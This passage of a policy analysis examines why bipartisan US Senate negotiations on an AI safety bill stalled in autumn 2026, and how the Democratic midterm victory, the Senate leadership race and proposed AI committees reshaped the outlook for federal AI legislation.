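Trump's opposition is well documented, but its effect on the talks is less clear. On social media he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", and on 14 September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He added that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Rozen took this to suggest that Trump would not sign a bill with new rules. The bill was struggling to reach 60 votes in the Senate, so it was not going to get the 67 needed there to override a veto.

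There are two reasons to doubt that Trump was the main cause. Gold had reported the disagreements three days before that post, and Thune kept negotiating after it. Trump also did not oppose every AI law. His December 2025 order had asked Congress for a statute overriding state AI laws, and the draft would have given him part of that. Presidents can often be bargained with when they want only half of a bill, and Thune seems to have been counting on this.

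Still, his posts probably cost the negotiators Republican votes. A senator who supported the bill would have taken a risk for something the president called a hoax. Cruz may have felt this too, since Trump's endorsement seems to have mattered so much to the July markup. The posts help explain why the talks did not recover in the second half of September, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

Democrats disagreed publicly from the start. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, wanted government scientists to do the testing. Ro Khanna of California posted a five-step plan that included certifying new models, criminal penalties for companies and a new federal agency, and Sanders was preparing a bill to ban superintelligence. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries cited Trahan's work as an example of what the party was doing, although other Democrats disliked that her bill would have overridden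 some state laws.

This would have made 60 votes hard to find, but it is weak evidence about why the talks stalled. No one has reported that Cantwell or another Democrat made Klobuchar withdraw an offer. Republicans were also divided, and Thune had the harder job of persuading his party to accept new regulation that its president opposed. If he had been close to bringing a bill to the floor, the Republican lunch of 15 September would have been a natural place to build support for it.

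The claim that Anthropic held up the bill comes only from anonymous sources, and Newsquawk's summary of Punchbowl's report does not say when the dispute happened. A dispute in September may have helped cause the stall, but one in October could only explain why the senators failed to revive the talks. The report also says that the three senators had been close to proposing a bill, which is hard to reconcile with the wide disagreements described in September unless they had made progress since then.

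The rest of the industry wasn't united either. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection" on 9 September. According to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day, urging them to pass foundational safety legislation. OpenAI's public support doesn't show what it asked for in private, but the senators could have gone ahead with that support and over Anthropic's objections. If they did stop because of Anthropic, they must have thought its endorsement was worth a delay, perhaps because Democrats would find it hard to defend a safety bill that the best-known safety company opposed.

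The idea that someone was waiting for the election has the least direct evidence. Waiting does make sense for Democrats who expected to win, because they had less reason to give up state laws in September if they might be writing the bill themselves in January. LaCasse reported that House Democrats were already preparing for a select committee on AI, with subpoena power, in case they regained the House.

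Waiting until after the election made much less sense for the negotiators. Klobuchar would lose her chance to pass the bill if she became governor, and Cruz would lose his chairmanship if Republicans lost the Senate. Trump could also still veto a Democratic bill in 2027. If anyone was waiting, it was probably the Democrats whose votes Klobuchar needed.

The talks most likely stalled because the senators had agreed on the outline of a bill but not on its hardest provisions, and had little time to settle them. After 14 September they probably also had less to gain from doing so, since Trump looked likely to veto the result. Anthropic may have made things worse, but nothing published so far shows that it, or any other single party, stopped the bill.

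### October and the midterm election

The three senators produced no bill in October, though more proposals appeared. Cantwell published her framework on October 7, and Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. About a week later, Punchbowl reported on the hold-up. Its report is the only sign of a possible revival before the election, and it describes an agreement that was already on hold.

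Democrats then won both chambers. According to *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026), they will take control when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote in a letter of 19 November that his party could hold as many as 56 Senate seats, after victories in states as Republican as Kansas, Mississippi and Texas (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026).

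The election result took away most of what the three negotiators could offer one another. Thune will no longer decide what reaches the Senate floor. Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, which would normally go to Cantwell, its senior Democrat. Klobuchar becomes governor on 4 January, a day after the new Congress meets. Cantwell, who was left out of the talks, is therefore likely to have more influence over the next bill than any of the three negotiators.

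With 56 seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to end debate on a bill, whereas Thune had needed at least seven Democrats. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and two thirds of the House. A strict bill could therefore pass Congress fairly easily and still be vetoed. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

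Trump's veto was the best reason Democrats still had to compromise in the lame duck. Trump was more likely to sign a bill with Cruz's name on it and some limits on state law than one written by Cantwell. Cruz had an even stronger reason to compromise, because his bargaining position would be much worse in January. But Democrats had just won an election and may not have wanted to make concessions on state law in their last weeks in the minority.

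Democrats also had a new reason to dislike the draft's central feature, the power it gave to the commerce secretary. On 23 November Jeffries, by then the Democrats' choice for speaker, promised to investigate what he called "corrupt abuse of power" by Secretary Lutnick and the Commerce Department. He was responding to the return of Nvidia's chief executive, a separate matter from model safety, but Democrats are unlikely to want a secretary they accuse of corruption to decide which AI companies must prove they are careful. They could avoid this by requiring tests automatically, as Cantwell proposed, or by giving the decisions to an independent body.

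### The leadership race and the proposed AI committees

AI safety became an issue in the contest to lead the new Senate majority. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Schumer for the post in November. Hickenlooper addressed his letter to both of them and asked for a "day-one plan" for AI regulation. He wanted policies to build up outside evaluation of models, reduce cyber and biological risks, and hold companies accountable. He also suggested that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without people directing the work.

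That last idea goes well beyond anything reported about the September draft. It would restrict how companies do research as well as what they release, and it would be hard to define. AI already helps write the code for new models, so a law would have to specify how much human involvement is enough.

Van Hollen answered on 23 November with his own plan, which Giella (2026) describes in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*. He promised to move bipartisan bills on AI safety, affordability and national security through the Senate. The safety measures would include mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies and liability for developers whose products cause harm. Unlike the draft Rozen described, his plan would not make evaluation depend on a decision by the secretary or have companies answer only to the Commerce Department. He also wanted "enforceable guardrails today" while Congress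 worked on a longer-term framework, which suggests a narrow first bill followed by a broader one.

Several Democrats wanted Congress to set up a new committee on AI, but they had different kinds in mind.

- **A Senate select committee.** Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan one on 29 September, the day the stall became public, according to Keith (2026), in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*. Hickenlooper proposed one again in his letter, with its own "power and resources".
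- **A joint committee.** Van Hollen preferred a bipartisan panel drawn from both chambers, while existing committees kept a strong role in overseeing the industry.
- **A House select committee.** Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu led this effort, and Jeffries was reportedly open to it before the election.

A new committee would let senators and their staff learn about AI safety in one place and compare the rival bills, which gave power to several departments.

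Whether the committee could also produce a law depends on its powers. The Senate's Select Committee on Intelligence can send bills to the floor, unlike most select committees. Hickenlooper wrote that his committee would "complement" the existing ones, which sounds more like an advisory role. Giving it power over legislation would take that power from chairs who have just waited two years to get it back, and Cantwell would have the most to lose. LaCasse noted the same difficulty in the House, where Democrats on committees that already oversee AI might not support a new one.

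A new committee could also cause delay. It would have to find members, hire staff and hold hearings, which could easily take up the first half of 2027. Senators who wanted quick action would do better to let the Commerce Committee start with the bills it already has and leave later work to the new committee.

### What became of the draft

By early December nobody had reported that the senators had introduced the draft, or that Cruz had held the lame-duck markup he mentioned in September. Attention had moved to the next Congress. On 20 November, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described Senate Democrats as debating how to set up guardrails quickly once the new Congress began. Two weeks later, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) again presented AI safety as a Democratic project.

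The annual defense bill was the obvious way to pass something in the time left. A measure attached to it does not need its own floor time, and a president can block that measure only by vetoing the whole bill. Gold reported in September that senators had already sought to add an antitrust exemption for AI companies to the bill, and after the election lawmakers were discussing including new export controls. But there is no report that anyone attached the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft.

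The draft would have been hard to attach to the final defense bill. Party leaders and the heads of the armed services committees negotiate that bill, and they tend to drop additions that might lose it votes. The draft had no public text, had never been through a committee, and contained limits on state law like those House Republicans had failed to get into the previous year's defense bill. Johnson, who remained speaker until January, would also have had to accept it.

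The senators never introduced the draft, so no bill will lapse when the old Congress ends on 3 January. The offices and companies that commented on the draft still have its text, and any senator could introduce all or part of it in the new Congress. Cruz could do so from the minority, though he would need a new Democratic partner and probably Cantwell's permission for a markup.
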